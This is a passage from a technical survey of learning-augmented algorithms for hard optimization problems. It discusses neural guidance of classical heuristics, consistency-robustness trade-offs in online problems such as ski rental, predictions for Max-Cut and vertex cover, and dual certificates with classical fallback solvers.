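| Guided by a network trained with I-MLE, best of 20 runs | 10.5% | 61.4% |
| Guided by a network trained by comparing solutions, best of 20 runs | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| Christofides's algorithm | 8.7% | 11.9% |

All the tours are valid, but guidance from two of the three networks made the algorithm much worse. With 100 cities, their mean ratios exceeded the 1.5 that Christofides's algorithm guarantees. The third network improved the algorithm, though part of that gain may come from the extra runs, since the reported time for unguided insertion matches a single run.

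The method did better on the minimum k-cut problem, which asks for the set of edges with the smallest total weight whose removal leaves exactly k connected parts. On unweighted graphs with 100 vertices, guidance reduced the mean gap of the Karger–Stein algorithm from 3.6 to 0.4 percent, while the time per run rose from 0.33 to 0.40 seconds. The algorithm merges vertices at random and compares the cuts it finds. Mielke and colleagues noticed "degenerate behavior" when it used the altered weights for both merging and comparing. Results improved when it compared the cuts by their original weights, so the network's mistakes could no longer make a bad cut look like the best one.

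Keeping the better of two solutions would restore a guarantee here too. During training, Mielke and colleagues run the algorithm on both the altered and the original graph and pool the solutions, but in use they run it only on the altered graph. On the 100-city test set, Christofides's algorithm took 4.5 seconds and 20 guided runs took about 86 seconds. Also running Christofides's algorithm on the original graph, and keeping whichever tour is shorter by original length, would add about 5 percent to the time and guarantee a tour at most 1.5 times the optimal length.

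Using predictions to change a classical algorithm's input can also give a proven bound. Antoniadis, Eliáš and colleagues (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for Combinatorial Optimization with Predictions*, set the weight of every item that a predictor selects to zero and then run an approximation algorithm. They bound the ratio for the original weights, but the bound gets worse as the prediction does. Suppose the algorithm has factor 2 and the optimum is 100. If the wrongly selected items weigh 5 in total and the missed items weigh 10, the ratio is at most 1.15. If the wrongly selected items weigh 500 instead, the bound exceeds 6.

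### Handing part of the instance to an exact method

Some hybrids let a solver make the difficult decisions and compute the rest exactly. Li, Neumann and colleagues do this for graphs using tree decompositions. A tree decomposition covers a graph with overlapping sets of vertices, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. The two endpoints of every edge share at least one bag, and the bags that contain any given vertex are connected in the tree. The width is one less than the size of the largest bag.

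Dynamic programming works up this tree and stores the best partial solution for each way of deciding the vertices in a bag. It finds an optimal solution, but its running time grows roughly as 2 to the power of the width. According to Li, Neumann and colleagues, this is practical for a power network with width 10 but not for a road network with width 50. Their hybrid lowers the width first:

1. Build a tree decomposition with a fast heuristic.
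2. Choose a set M of vertices, called a modulator, whose removal from the bags reduces the width to a chosen target.
3. Run any solver on the whole graph and keep only its decisions about the vertices in M.
4. Find the best way to complete those decisions by dynamic programming.

The result is never worse than the solver's own solution, because that solution is one of the completions that step 4 considers. The hybrid therefore keeps any approximation factor proven for the solver in step 3, such as a factor of 2, but has no proven factor if that solver is a network without a guarantee.

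Suppose a network wrongly leaves the centre of a star with k leaves out of the cover. The approximation ratio then depends on the target width. With a target width of 1, M is empty because a star already has width 1, so dynamic programming doesn't use the network's decision and returns the centre. With a target width of 0, M contains only the centre, so the network's wrong decision is kept. The best completion then includes all k leaves, for a ratio of k.

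Finding the smallest modulator for a given decomposition is NP-hard, though an exact solver took about a second on average in the experiments. The guarantee doesn't require the smallest one, so a user who needs a polynomial bound on running time can choose M greedily and leave more decisions to the solver.

The result also depends on where the decisions in step 3 come from. In one variant, Li, Neumann and colleagues run a randomized greedy rule many times and use the decisions from the best run, so the result is at least as good as that run. In another, they take a majority vote on each vertex in M. The combined votes may not match any single run, so this variant can return something worse than the best run.

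Li, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Neural Tractability via Structure*, apply the same idea to neural solvers. If S is the network's cover and V is the weight of the best cover that agrees with S on M, then

w(S) − OPT = (w(S) − V) + (V − OPT)

Dynamic programming removes the first term. The second term comes from the network's wrong decisions on M and has no bound. The paper's claim that the method "certifies" the best achievable solution therefore applies only to solutions that agree with the network on M, all of which may be far from optimal.

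On random regular graphs, the first term was small. On the smaller and sparser ones, the hybrid reduced the average cover from 561.59 vertices to 561.50. Better decisions on M helped more. When Li, Chen and Guo repeatedly discarded some of the network's choices at random and let it choose again, the average size of the best of 20 covers fell from 557.50 vertices to 554.15. This variant is guaranteed only to match the last solution the network produced, which could be worse than its first.

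They also use the dynamic program to train a network, by showing it which of its choices ruled out every optimal completion. This training raised the share of test graphs on which the network found an optimal completion by up to 33.5 percentage points. But the trained network runs without the dynamic program, so it has no guarantee.

*Improved Approximations* divides vertex cover by degree instead.

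*Improved Approximations for Hard Graph Problems using Predictions* (2025) gives a method for vertex cover that starts from noisy hints about which vertices belong to an optimal cover. Each hint is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, but a vertex with many edges receives many hints, and combining them gives a reliable prediction. The method uses these predictions to cover the edges at high-degree vertices. A classical algorithm then covers the remaining edges, where it can guarantee an approximation ratio slightly below 2 because the remaining graph has limited degree.

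If each hint is right with probability ½ + ε, the expected ratio is below 2 by an amount that shrinks slowly as ε does. A vertex counts as high-degree only if it has at least 100·ln(1/ε)/ε² neighbours, or about 23,000 for ε = 0.1, so on most graphs the classical algorithm would choose the whole cover. The theorem also assumes that errors are random, whereas a trained network may make the same mistake at every edge of a vertex. A user who doubts the hints can run a plain factor-2 algorithm as well and keep the lighter cover.

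## Algorithms that use predictions and limit the loss when these are wrong

In an online problem, the instance arrives piece by piece and each decision is final, so an algorithm cannot wait for two complete solutions and keep the better one. Suppose a company needs a server for an unknown number of days and can either rent it by the day or buy it at once. By the time the company knows which option was cheaper, it has already spent the money. An online algorithm therefore has to limit its dependence on a prediction while it is still making decisions.

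### Competitive ratio, consistency and robustness

The competitive ratio of an online algorithm for a minimization problem is the largest value of ALG(I)/OPT(I) over all instances I, where ALG(I) is the algorithm's cost and OPT(I) is the lowest possible cost when the whole instance is known in advance. For a maximization problem, it is the smallest value. This is a worst-case approximation ratio, but the algorithm is limited by missing information rather than computing time, so limits on competitive ratios hold even if P = NP.

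Now suppose the algorithm also receives a prediction, such as a network's estimate of the number of days. Let η be the prediction's error and c(η) the algorithm's worst ratio over all instances and predictions with that error. The algorithm's consistency is c(0), its worst ratio when the prediction is right. Its robustness is the largest value of c(η), its worst ratio however wrong the prediction is. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii introduced both terms in a 2018 paper on caching.

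### Renting or buying skis

The standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for b units, and doesn't know how many days the season will last. If it lasts x days, the lowest possible cost is the smaller of x and b.

If b is 100, the classical rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. If the season ends before then, the skier has paid the minimum. Otherwise they pay 199 instead of 100, a ratio of 1.99. For a general b the ratio is just under 2, and no deterministic rule does better without a prediction.

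*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024), the corrected full version of a 2018 conference paper, adds a prediction y of the season's length. The obvious rule is to buy on the first day if y is at least b and otherwise never buy. This rule is optimal when the prediction is right and never costs more than OPT + η. But if the prediction is 50 days and the season lasts 5,000, the skier pays 5,000 instead of 100, and the ratio grows with the length of the season.

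Their robust rule has a parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the prediction:

1. If y ≥ b, buy at the start of day λb, rounded up.
2. If y < b, buy at the start of day b/λ, rounded up.

With b = 100 and λ = ½, the skier buys on day 50 if the prediction is at least 100 days, and on day 200 otherwise. If a prediction of at least 100 days is right, they pay 49 in rent and 100 for the skis, a ratio of 1.49. The worst case for this prediction is a season that ends on day 50, when they have paid 149 instead of 50, a ratio of 2.98. If a prediction below 100 days is right, they rent throughout and pay the minimum. If it is wrong and the season lasts 200 days or more, they pay 199 + 100 = 299 instead of 100. The ratio is at most 1.5 when the prediction is right and never above 3.

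In general the rule has consistency 1 + λ and robustness 1 + 1/λ:

| λ | Buy on day, if y ≥ 100 | Buy on day, if y < 100 | Ratio if the prediction is right | Ratio never exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 400 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |

The last row is the classical rule, which ignores the prediction. Between the two extremes, Kumar and colleagues prove that the ratio is also at most

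1 + λ + η/((1 − λ)·OPT)

With λ = ½ and an optimum of 100, for example, an error of 10 days raises the bound from 1.5 to 1.7.

Choosing the day at random improves the trade-off. The randomized rule of Kumar and colleagues has consistency 1.27 and robustness 2.61 for b = 100 and λ = ½. These figures bound the expected cost for any season whose length doesn't depend on the skier's random choice.

Consistency and robustness cover only a correct prediction and the worst case, and two later papers refine them. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) defines both quantities separately for each value of the prediction. For a prediction below 100 days, buying on day 100 instead of day 200 still gives a ratio of 1 if the prediction is right, and lowers the worst ratio from 2.99 to 1.99. Buying on day 200 can cost less when the prediction is slightly wrong. If the prediction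 is 99 days and the season lasts 101, a skier who plans to buy on day 200 rents throughout and pays 101, while one who buys on day 100 pays 199.

*Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) starts from a required robustness r. If the skier can buy at any moment T, the ratio never exceeds r if and only if T lies between b/(r − 1) and b(r − 1). For r = 3 and b = 100, the range is 50 to 200. The paper's algorithms choose T within the range to minimize an average or tail-risk measure of the loss. A network could also choose T directly, and if the code forces its choice into the range, no training mistake can raise the ratio above 3.

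### Why some trade-off is unavoidable

Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, prove that no deterministic rule improves on the trade-off between consistency 1 + λ and robustness 1 + 1/λ when b is large. Suppose a rule has consistency 1.5, skis cost 100, and the prediction is 1,000 days. The rule must choose a day t to buy. If the prediction is right, the skier pays 99 + t when 100 would have been enough, so consistency requires t ≤ 51. But if the season ends on day t, the skier pays 99 + t when t would have been enough. Since t ≤ 51, the ratio is at least 150/51, or about 2.94. The rule can't avoid this because both seasons look the same until day t.

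Wei and Zhang use a linear program over the probabilities of buying on each day to show that randomized rules with robustness γ have a consistency of at least γ·ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)). This bound is 1.26 for γ = 2.61, almost exactly what the randomized rule achieves.

The same limit applies to vertex cover when the graph arrives piece by piece. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) proves that a deterministic algorithm with robustness 1 + 1/λ has a consistency of at least 1 + λ. The proof uses a star, where taking leaves one at a time corresponds to renting and taking the centre corresponds to buying.

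The trade-off is milder for some problems. One example is scheduling two jobs of unknown length on a machine that can switch between them, with the goal of minimizing the sum of their finishing times. Wei and Zhang give an algorithm with consistency 1 + λ and robustness 1 + 1/(1 + 6λ), for λ between 0 and ⅓, and prove that this trade-off is optimal. When consistency is close to 1, robustness is about 2, compared with 4/3 for the classical method of running both jobs at equal speed.

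### Slightly informative predictions for Max-Cut

An algorithm for an NP-hard offline problem has the whole instance, but a prediction can supply information about the optimal solution that would take too long to compute. *Max-Cut with ε-Accurate Predictions* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2024) studies predictions of which side of a fixed optimal cut each vertex is on. Each prediction is right with probability ½ + ε, and the errors at any two vertices are independent.

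Using the labels directly as a cut gains little. Suppose a graph has 1,000 edges, its best cut has 900, and the labels are right 55 percent of the time (ε = 0.05). The predicted cut then has 504 edges on average, compared with 500 from coin tosses. The Goemans–Williamson algorithm guarantees about 790.

The labels are more useful in combination. A vertex's imbalance is the number of its neighbours on side 1 of the optimal cut minus the number on side −1. Each predicted label equals 2ε times the true one on average, so the sum of the neighbours' labels divided by 2ε estimates the imbalance. If a vertex has 10,000 neighbours, 7,000 of them on side 1, the true imbalance is 4,000. With ε = 0.05, the estimate is typically within about 1,000 of that. With 100 neighbours split in the same proportion, the true imbalance is 40 and the typical error is about 100, so the estimate is useless. The number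 of neighbours has to be well above 1/ε², which is 400 here.

Cohen-Addad and colleagues therefore treat two kinds of graph differently. If most of the edge weight lies at vertices whose weight is spread over many neighbours, they solve a linear program for fractional labels that agree with the estimated imbalances, then round the labels at random. This gives a cut that is close to optimal with high probability. For other graphs, they ignore the predictions and use a classical algorithm that rounds a semidefinite relaxation with a random hyperplane, then moves some vertices near the hyperplane to the other side if this cuts more edges. This algorithm's gain over the 0.878 ratio shrinks roughly with the square of the number of neighbours.

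Combining the two cases gives an expected ratio of 0.878 plus a term of order ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. For labels that are right 60 percent of the time, ε⁴ is 0.0001, and the unstated constant may make the gain even smaller. Any fixed advantage over guessing therefore improves the guarantee, but the proven improvement is too small to matter in practice.

Fewer but fully reliable labels help more. If the predictor gives the correct label of each vertex with probability ε and no label otherwise, Cohen-Addad and colleagues obtain a ratio of about 0.858 + 0.142·(2ε − ε²). With 10 percent of the labels, the ratio is 0.885. Below about 8 percent, the ratio is less than 0.878, but a simpler method that fixes the known vertices in the relaxation gives 0.878 + 0.122·ε².

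This is consistent with the hardness of exceeding 0.878, because the hardness theorem concerns algorithms that receive only the graph. If a polynomial-time network could supply such labels for every graph, with the same ε > 0, the network and the algorithm together would exceed the threshold and give a fast randomized algorithm for 3-SAT. If no such algorithm exists, every fast network fails to meet the conditions on some graphs. A fast network may still meet them on graphs that resemble ones an exact solver has already processed.

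The user can also run the Goemans–Williamson algorithm and keep the larger cut, so the ratio is at least 0.878 in expectation even if the labels are no better than coin tosses. Unlike in ski rental, this protection only adds running time and doesn't reduce the benefit of good predictions.

### Results for other NP-hard problems

*Improved Approximations for Hard Graph Problems using Predictions* also applies the noisy edge hints from the previous section to problems other than vertex cover. For Max-Cut, the hints raise the gain from order ε⁴ to order ε². For set cover, where the best classical factor grows with the logarithm of the number of elements, the factor becomes a constant times log(1/ε), regardless of instance size. For maximum independent set, where no fast algorithm guarantees any constant ratio unless P = NP, the ratio becomes a constant for any fixed ε.

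With only one hint per vertex, a bound can easily be worse than the classical one. For vertex cover, Antoniadis and colleagues' method has an approximation ratio of at most 1 + (wrongly selected + missed)/OPT, where the terms in parentheses are numbers of vertices and OPT is the size of the smallest cover. Suppose a graph has 1,000 vertices, its smallest cover has 100, and the predictor is right about each vertex 60 percent of the time. It then wrongly selects about 360 vertices and misses about 40, so the bound is about 5. When the errors total at most OPT, the bound is the best possible unless P = NP.

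The k-means clustering problem is to divide points into k groups that are as compact as possible. According to *From Estimates to Schedules* (2026), several algorithms achieve a factor of 1 + O(α) when at most a fraction α of the predicted labels in each cluster are wrong. That paper studies how to assign jobs to machines when each job can run only on some of them. Without predictions, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a factor below 3/2 for this problem unless P = NP. *Learning-Augmented Approximation for Unrelated-Machines Makespan Scheduling* (2026) develops a framework for a more general version, in which a job's running time can differ arbitrarily between machines. It notes that the right thing to predict depends on the problem. For ordering problems, for example, researchers have used predictions of which of two elements comes first.

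### Training a network against an adversary

Developers can also train a network to do well in the worst case, instead of protecting a classical algorithm from bad predictions. Zuzic, Wang and colleagues did this for the AdWords problem in *Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training* (2020). In this problem, advertisers with fixed budgets bid on slots that arrive one at a time. The algorithm must immediately assign each slot to an advertiser or to nobody, and the goal is to maximize total revenue.

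A greedy rule assigns each slot to the highest bidder with money left, and can end up with only about half the best possible revenue. The MSVV algorithm first multiplies each bid by 1 − e^(−s), where s is the fraction of the advertiser's budget that remains, so it favours advertisers with more of their budget left. When bids are small compared with budgets, it guarantees a ratio of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, which is the best possible.

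Zuzic and colleagues trained two networks against each other. One allocates slots, and the other constructs whole instances with 25 slots and 5 advertisers on which the first does badly. They stored the hardest instances and repeatedly trained the allocator on the worst of a random sample of them. They also trained versions using instances from a power-law distribution in most training steps. The table gives mean ratios for five advertisers on that distribution and on instances designed to defeat the greedy rule.

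| Algorithm | Instances designed to defeat greedy | Power-law instances |
|---|---|---|
| MSVV | 0.714 | 0.939 |
| Greedy | 0.636 | 0.993 |
| Network, power-law training only | 0.622 | 0.989 |
| Network, 90% power-law training | 0.708 | 0.984 |
| Network, adversarial training only | 0.714 | 0.878 |

A solver trained only against the adversary matched MSVV on the hard instances, but did 11 percentage points worse on the power-law instances than one trained only on those. Training on a mixture of the two reduced performance on the power-law instances by only half a point and kept most of the gain on the hard instances. The power-law instances favour the greedy rule because the researchers set the budgets to make it close to optimal.

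None of these networks has a proven competitive ratio, and Zuzic and colleagues say they know of no practical way to certify one. Even with 25 slots, 5 advertisers and bids of 0 or 1, there are 2¹²⁵ possible instances, or about 4 × 10³⁷. The worst ratio their adversary found was close to the theoretical optimum, but another search might find a lower one. On larger instances of the type designed to make the greedy algorithm do badly, with 400 slots and 20 advertisers, the network's mean ratio was 0.65, compared with 0.69 for MSVV.

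### Restricting what a network may do

A learned solver can be proved to keep a worst-case bound if it overrules its network whenever the network's choice could break that bound. *Learning for Edge-Weighted Online Bipartite Matching with Robustness Guarantees* (Li, Yang and Ren, 2023) presents such a solver, called LOMAR. Items such as users arrive one at a time, and LOMAR either matches each to one of a fixed set of resources or skips it. Each match earns a reward, and each resource has a limited capacity. LOMAR simulates a classical algorithm, the "expert", on the same arrivals and must always earn at least a fraction ρ of what the expert earns.

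Comparing the rewards so far is not enough. Suppose a resource can serve one user, ρ is 0.4 and rewards can be as high as 5. The first user offers 1. The network accepts and the expert skips, so the network is ahead. The second user then offers 5, which only the expert can still accept. The network ends with 1, below the required 0.4 × 5 = 2.

LOMAR therefore follows the network's choice only if

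reward so far, including this choice ≥ ρ·(expert's reward so far + reserve)

To calculate the reserve, LOMAR takes how many more times the solver has used each resource than the expert has, and multiplies this by the largest reward that resource could earn. In the example, accepting the first user would make the left side 1 and the right side 0.4 × (0 + 5) = 2, so LOMAR copies the expert and skips the user.

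Once this condition holds, LOMAR can always preserve it. If it copies the expert, both earn the same reward and the reserve doesn't change. If the resource is full and it can't copy the expert, it skips. The expert's reward then rises by at most the maximum reward, but the reserve falls by the full maximum. The bound therefore holds for any network weights. If the expert always earns at least a fraction λ of the optimum, LOMAR earns at least a fraction ρλ of it.

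This guarantee can be weak because it depends on the expert. If matches are irrevocable and every reward lies between 1 and 5, the greedy expert guarantees only a sixth of the optimum, so LOMAR with ρ = 0.8 guarantees about 13 percent.

Li, Yang and Ren tested LOMAR on 1,000 instances of matching 60 users to 10 films. For each value of ρ, they trained a network with the restriction in place.

| Solver | Mean reward | Worst observed ratio to the optimum |
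|---|---|---|
| Optimum, knowing all arrivals | 13.21 | 1 |
| Unrestricted network | 12.91 | 0.544 |
| LOMAR, ρ = 0.4 | 12.36 | 0.819 |
| LOMAR, ρ = 0.6 | 11.99 | 0.807 |
| LOMAR, ρ = 0.8 | 11.56 | 0.765 |
| Greedy expert | 11.00 | 0.723 |

With ρ = 0.4, the restriction reduced the mean reward by 4 percent and greatly improved the worst result. Stricter settings gave a stronger guarantee but did worse on both measures, because they kept LOMAR closer to the greedy expert.

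*Online bipartite matching with imperfect advice* (2024) criticizes LOMAR because it can have a consistency of 1 only when ρ = 0, since for any larger ρ it may overrule a perfect network. The same paper proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable when every match is worth 1 and arrivals can come in any order. In that setting, no algorithm has both a consistency of 1 and a robustness above ½, although a classical algorithm guarantees 0.632 without predictions. To see why, suppose either of two advertisers, A and B, could take the first slot, and the prediction is that only B will want the second. An algorithm with a consistency of 1 must give the first slot to A. If only A turns out to want the second slot, the algorithm fills one slot, when giving the first to B would have let it fill both.

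### When nobody knows the error

These theorems express the benefit of a prediction in terms of its error, but a network normally outputs only the prediction. The robustness bounds don't require the user to know the error, so a skier who knows nothing about the predictor can use λ = ½ and never pay more than 3 times the minimum. But they need to know something about the predictor's errors to decide whether λ = ½ is better than the classical rule. If the ratio is 1.5 whenever the prediction is right and 3 whenever it is wrong, the mean ratio is below 2 only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time. The skier can estimate how often it is right from past seasons, whose true lengths are known.

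For an NP-hard problem, the prediction error is often unknown because measuring it requires an optimal solution. Cohen-Addad and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by running the Max-Cut algorithm with many values of ε and keeping the largest cut, so the user doesn't need to know how accurate the labels are.

The assumption about how errors are distributed is harder to satisfy. The conference version of *Learning-Augmented Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Related Problems*, by Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, emphasizes that pairwise independence is enough, because labels from a single model are unlikely to be fully independent. But even pairwise independence can fail. If all the vertices in a ring of ten start with the same numbers, a graph neural network gives them all the same label. Five of the labels are right, but the errors are completely dependent and the predicted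 cut is empty.

Unequal accuracy is another problem. Suppose a vertex has 1,000 neighbours on each side of the optimal cut, and the network labels all the neighbours on side 1 correctly but only 55 percent of those on side −1. The labels add up to about 900 instead of 0, and dividing by a different 2ε doesn't correct this. Cohen-Addad and colleagues acknowledge that their approach breaks down when accuracy varies widely between vertices, even if every label is more likely right than wrong. *What to Predict for Efficient Scheduling on Parallel Machines* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier research, which typically fixes one form of prediction and doesn't examine how different kinds of noise affect its usefulness.

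*CASP* (2026) objects to predicting solutions of NP-hard problems. It argues that a predictor that outputs near-optimal solutions has already solved the problem, and that no polynomial-time procedure can make a weaker predictor's advice trustworthy. The first claim rules out a fast predictor that works on every instance, but not one that works on a particular user's instances. The second is too strong if it means that weak advice is useless, since the Max-Cut theorem gets a better ratio from labels that are only slightly more accurate than random guesses. But that theorem requires the labels to have nearly equal accuracy and pairwise independent errors, and a user can't check either condition from the labels alone.

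## Certifying the quality of a single solution

A user can check a solution even if nobody knows how accurate the predictor that helped produce it is. This requires a certificate, which is data that lets anyone quickly verify how far the solution can be from the optimum. Unlike a worst-case guarantee, which covers every instance in advance, a certificate covers a single solution after a solver has found it.

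### Checking one cover

Suppose a network returns a vertex cover of weight 57, and another program returns a feasible edge packing, which gives each edge a nonnegative value so that the values of the edges at each vertex add up to at most that vertex's weight. If the packing totals 50, the optimum lies between 50 and 57, because no cover can weigh less than the total of a feasible packing. The network's cover is therefore at most 57/50 = 1.14 times the optimum. Checking that the cover is valid and the packing is feasible takes one pass over the graph, and works the same way whether they came from a classical algorithm, an untrained network or a guess.

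The 14 percent gap may come from a cover that is too heavy or from prices that are too low, and the certificate doesn't show which. A user who needs a smaller gap can look for a lighter cover, try to raise the prices or run an exact solver. If 14 percent is good enough, they can stop. The option to stop there is an advantage over keeping the better of two solutions, which requires running the classical algorithm on every instance.

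### Turning predictions into valid bounds

A network can predict the prices, but its predictions will rarely be exactly fair, and unfair prices don't bound the optimum. One remedy is to scale them down. Let q(e) ≥ 0 be the predicted price of edge e, and let load(v) be the sum of the predicted prices at vertex v. For an edge e = uv, set

p(e) = q(e) / max(1, load(u)/w(u), load(v)/w(v))

If the prices at a vertex add up to 1.5 times its weight, each of them is divided by at least 1.5, so the new prices are fair.

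For example, a network might predict a value of 0.6 for both edges of the path a–b–c, whose vertices weigh 0.4, 1 and 0.9. The edge values then add up to 1.5 times the weight of a at that vertex and 1.2 times the weight of b at that one. Scaling lowers the value of ab to 0.4 and that of bc to 0.5, for a total of 0.9. The cover {b} weighs 1, so it is certified to be within a factor of 1.11 of the optimum. The value of bc can still rise by 0.1, which brings the total to 1 and proves that {b} is optimal.

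Raising each price as far as fairness allows in this last step also limits how loose the bound can be. Every edge then has at least one tight endpoint, so the tight vertices form a cover that weighs at most twice the total price. The bound is therefore at least half the optimum, even if the network predicted zero for every edge.

Another remedy leaves the predicted prices alone and subtracts a correction:

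bound = Σ q(e) − Σ max(0, load(v) − w(v))

This bound is valid because the loads of the vertices in any cover sum to at least Σ q(e), and each load exceeds the vertex's weight by at most max(0, load(v) − w(v)). On the path, the bound is 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is weaker than the 0.9 from scaling.

The correction is a special case of the method in *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization* (Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2024). In that method, a network predicts only some of the dual variables, and a formula fills in the rest so that all the dual constraints hold. For problems whose variables have finite upper and lower limits, the formula is as simple as the one above, and it gives the best bound possible for the predicted values. Training raises the average bound directly, so it needs no solved instances.

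On relaxations of knapsack problems with several constraints, the predicted bounds were on average 0.07 to 1.93 percent from the relaxed optimum, depending on problem size, and never more than 3.31 percent from it. On a nonlinear production planning problem, the averages were between 0.23 and 1.03 percent, but the worst bound, though still valid, was 21.68 percent off. A general-purpose method for repairing network outputs did much worse on both problems. On production planning, its outputs often violated the dual constraints, and outputs that violate them don't guarantee a valid bound.

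*Neural Dual Bounds* (Vyas, Malhotra et al., 2026) applies the same principle to finding the most probable values of the variables in a probabilistic model. The score to maximize is a sum of parts that share variables. Maximizing each part separately gives an upper bound, because the separate maxima can use different values for the same variable. For example, suppose two parts share one variable. Setting it to 0 scores 0 in the first part and 2 in the second, while setting it to 1 scores 3 in the first and 0 in the second. The best total is 3, but the separate maxima add up to 5.

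The network tightens the bound by moving score between parts. If it adds 2 to the first part's score for the value 0 and subtracts 2 from the second part's, the separate maxima become 3 and 0, and the bound is exact. If it moves 4 in the wrong direction, the bound rises to 9. The bound is valid in both cases because the amounts added and subtracted cancel for any consistent choice of values. Vyas and colleagues point out that it is therefore valid whether the network is trained, untrained or adversarial.

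The predictions mainly serve as a starting point for a classical method that improves the bound step by step. After ten steps, the bounds on 11 of 15 benchmark models were at least as tight for every test query as those from the standard starting point.

A statistical bound lacks this certainty. *Tightening optimality gap with confidence through conformal prediction* (2025) uses held-out instances to calibrate tighter bounds that hold with a chosen probability. At 95 percent confidence, as many as one bound in twenty may be false, and the user can't tell which. This may be acceptable when reporting average quality, but in branch and bound a single false bound can cause the solver to discard the optimal solution.

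### OptGNN's certificates

The vectors that OptGNN computes for Max-Cut also yield an upper bound on every cut. Assign any number λ(i) to each vertex i. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix with these numbers on its diagonal, a 1 for each pair of vertices joined by an edge, and 0 elsewhere. In a graph with n vertices and m edges,

every cut ≤ m/2 + ¼·(Σ λ(i) − n·μ)

The proof represents a cut as a vector x of signs. If A is the matrix of edges alone, the cut has m/2 − ¼·xᵀAx edges. Adding the numbers λ(i) to the diagonal raises xᵀAx by Σ λ(i), and the total is at least n·μ because x has squared length n.

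Any choice of λ gives a valid bound, but a better choice gives a tighter one. At the optimum of the semidefinite relaxation, the vector for each vertex i points exactly opposite to the sum of its neighbours' vectors, and the best value of λ(i) is the length of that sum. Yau and colleagues apply the same rule to the network's vectors, although these may not be optimal.

On a triangle, the optimal vectors are 120 degrees apart, so every λ(i) is 1, μ is 0 and the bound is 2.25, which equals the relaxed optimum. If a network instead places two vectors in one direction and the third opposite them, the rule gives λ values of 0, 0 and 2, so μ is −1 and the bound is 2.75. Since a cut contains a whole number of edges, both bounds prove that no cut has more than 2 edges.

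Yau and colleagues tested this on random graphs with 100 vertices. Computing a certificate took at most 0.02 seconds, while a general-purpose package took 0.5 seconds to solve the semidefinite program. The network's bounds were about 20 higher than the semidefinite ones. The main text reports 1,000 edges per graph, but the appendix gives an edge density of 0.1, which implies about 495. The semidefinite bound is always between half the number of edges and the full number, so a difference of 20 is 2 to 4 percent of that bound if the graphs have 1,000 edges, and 4 to 8 percent if they have 495. The network's bounds are useful for a quick check, but too loose to prove that a cut is within 1 percent of the optimum.

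### Falling back on a classical solver

If a solver computes its own gap, it can also decide when to hand an instance to a classical method. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, built such a solver for power grids. The task is to choose the output of each generator so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost, with a large penalty for overloading a line. For a tolerance ε chosen by the user, the solver works as follows:

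1. One network predicts the generators' outputs, and a repair step adjusts them until supply equals demand.
2. A second network predicts dual variables, and a formula completes them to give a valid lower bound on the cost.
3. If (cost − bound)/bound is at most ε, return the predicted outputs.
4. Otherwise, solve the instance exactly with a classical solver.

The cost is then at most 1 + ε times the optimum on every instance. Earlier research on similar networks had found average gaps below 1 percent but worst-case gaps above 100 percent, even on instances like those in training. Here such an instance would only take longer to solve, because the solver would detect the gap and fall back.

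Klamkin and colleagues tested the solver on batches of 240,000 instances for three models of the European grid. The table shows how many times faster it was than running the classical solver on every instance, with the networks trained for a tolerance of 1 percent.

| Nodes in the grid | Gap at most 0.5% | Gap at most 1% | Gap at most 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
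| 9,241 | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

They don't report how often the solver fell back, but the timings allow a rough estimate. On the largest grid, the classical solver takes 711 seconds for the batch and the networks take 0.64 seconds. A 925-fold speed-up implies a total of about 0.77 seconds, which leaves 0.13 seconds for the classical solver, or 0.02 percent of its usual work. If all instances took equally long, it would have solved about 40 of the 240,000. With a tolerance of 0.5 percent, the classical solver does about 1.5 percent of its usual work on the largest grid and about half on the smallest.

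The steep drop on the smallest grid comes from the training loss, max(gap − 1%, 0), which doesn't reward reducing a gap that is already below 1 percent. Training on the plain average gap instead gave a speed-up of 168 at a tolerance of 0.5 percent on that grid, but only 589 at 1 percent. A user should therefore choose a tolerance before training.

The speed-ups leave out training time, which was 28 to 70 minutes. The classical solver finishes a whole batch in 1.5 to 12 minutes on 24 processors, so the learned solver saves time overall only after about 6 batches on the largest grid and 19 on the smallest. The learned solver also ran on a powerful graphics processor, while the classical solver ran on ordinary processors.

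Some hybrids check the prediction without certifying a solution. *Learning-Augmented Scalable Linear Assignment Problem Optimization via Neural Dual Warm-Starts* (2026) matches two equal-sized groups, such as workers and jobs, at the lowest total cost. A network predicts dual variables to start an exact solver. If too few pairs have a cost equal to the sum of their two predicted dual variables, the program discards the prediction and starts the solver in the usual way. The threshold is chosen using validation data and carries no guarantee, but a wrong decision only wastes time because the solver is exact.

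### When an optimal solution gets a poor certificate

Power dispatch suits this approach because it is a linear program, so the best dual bound equals the optimal cost. With good enough networks, the gap between the solution's cost and the bound can shrink to zero. For an NP-hard problem, the relaxation's optimum may be far from the true optimum, and then better networks cannot close the gap.

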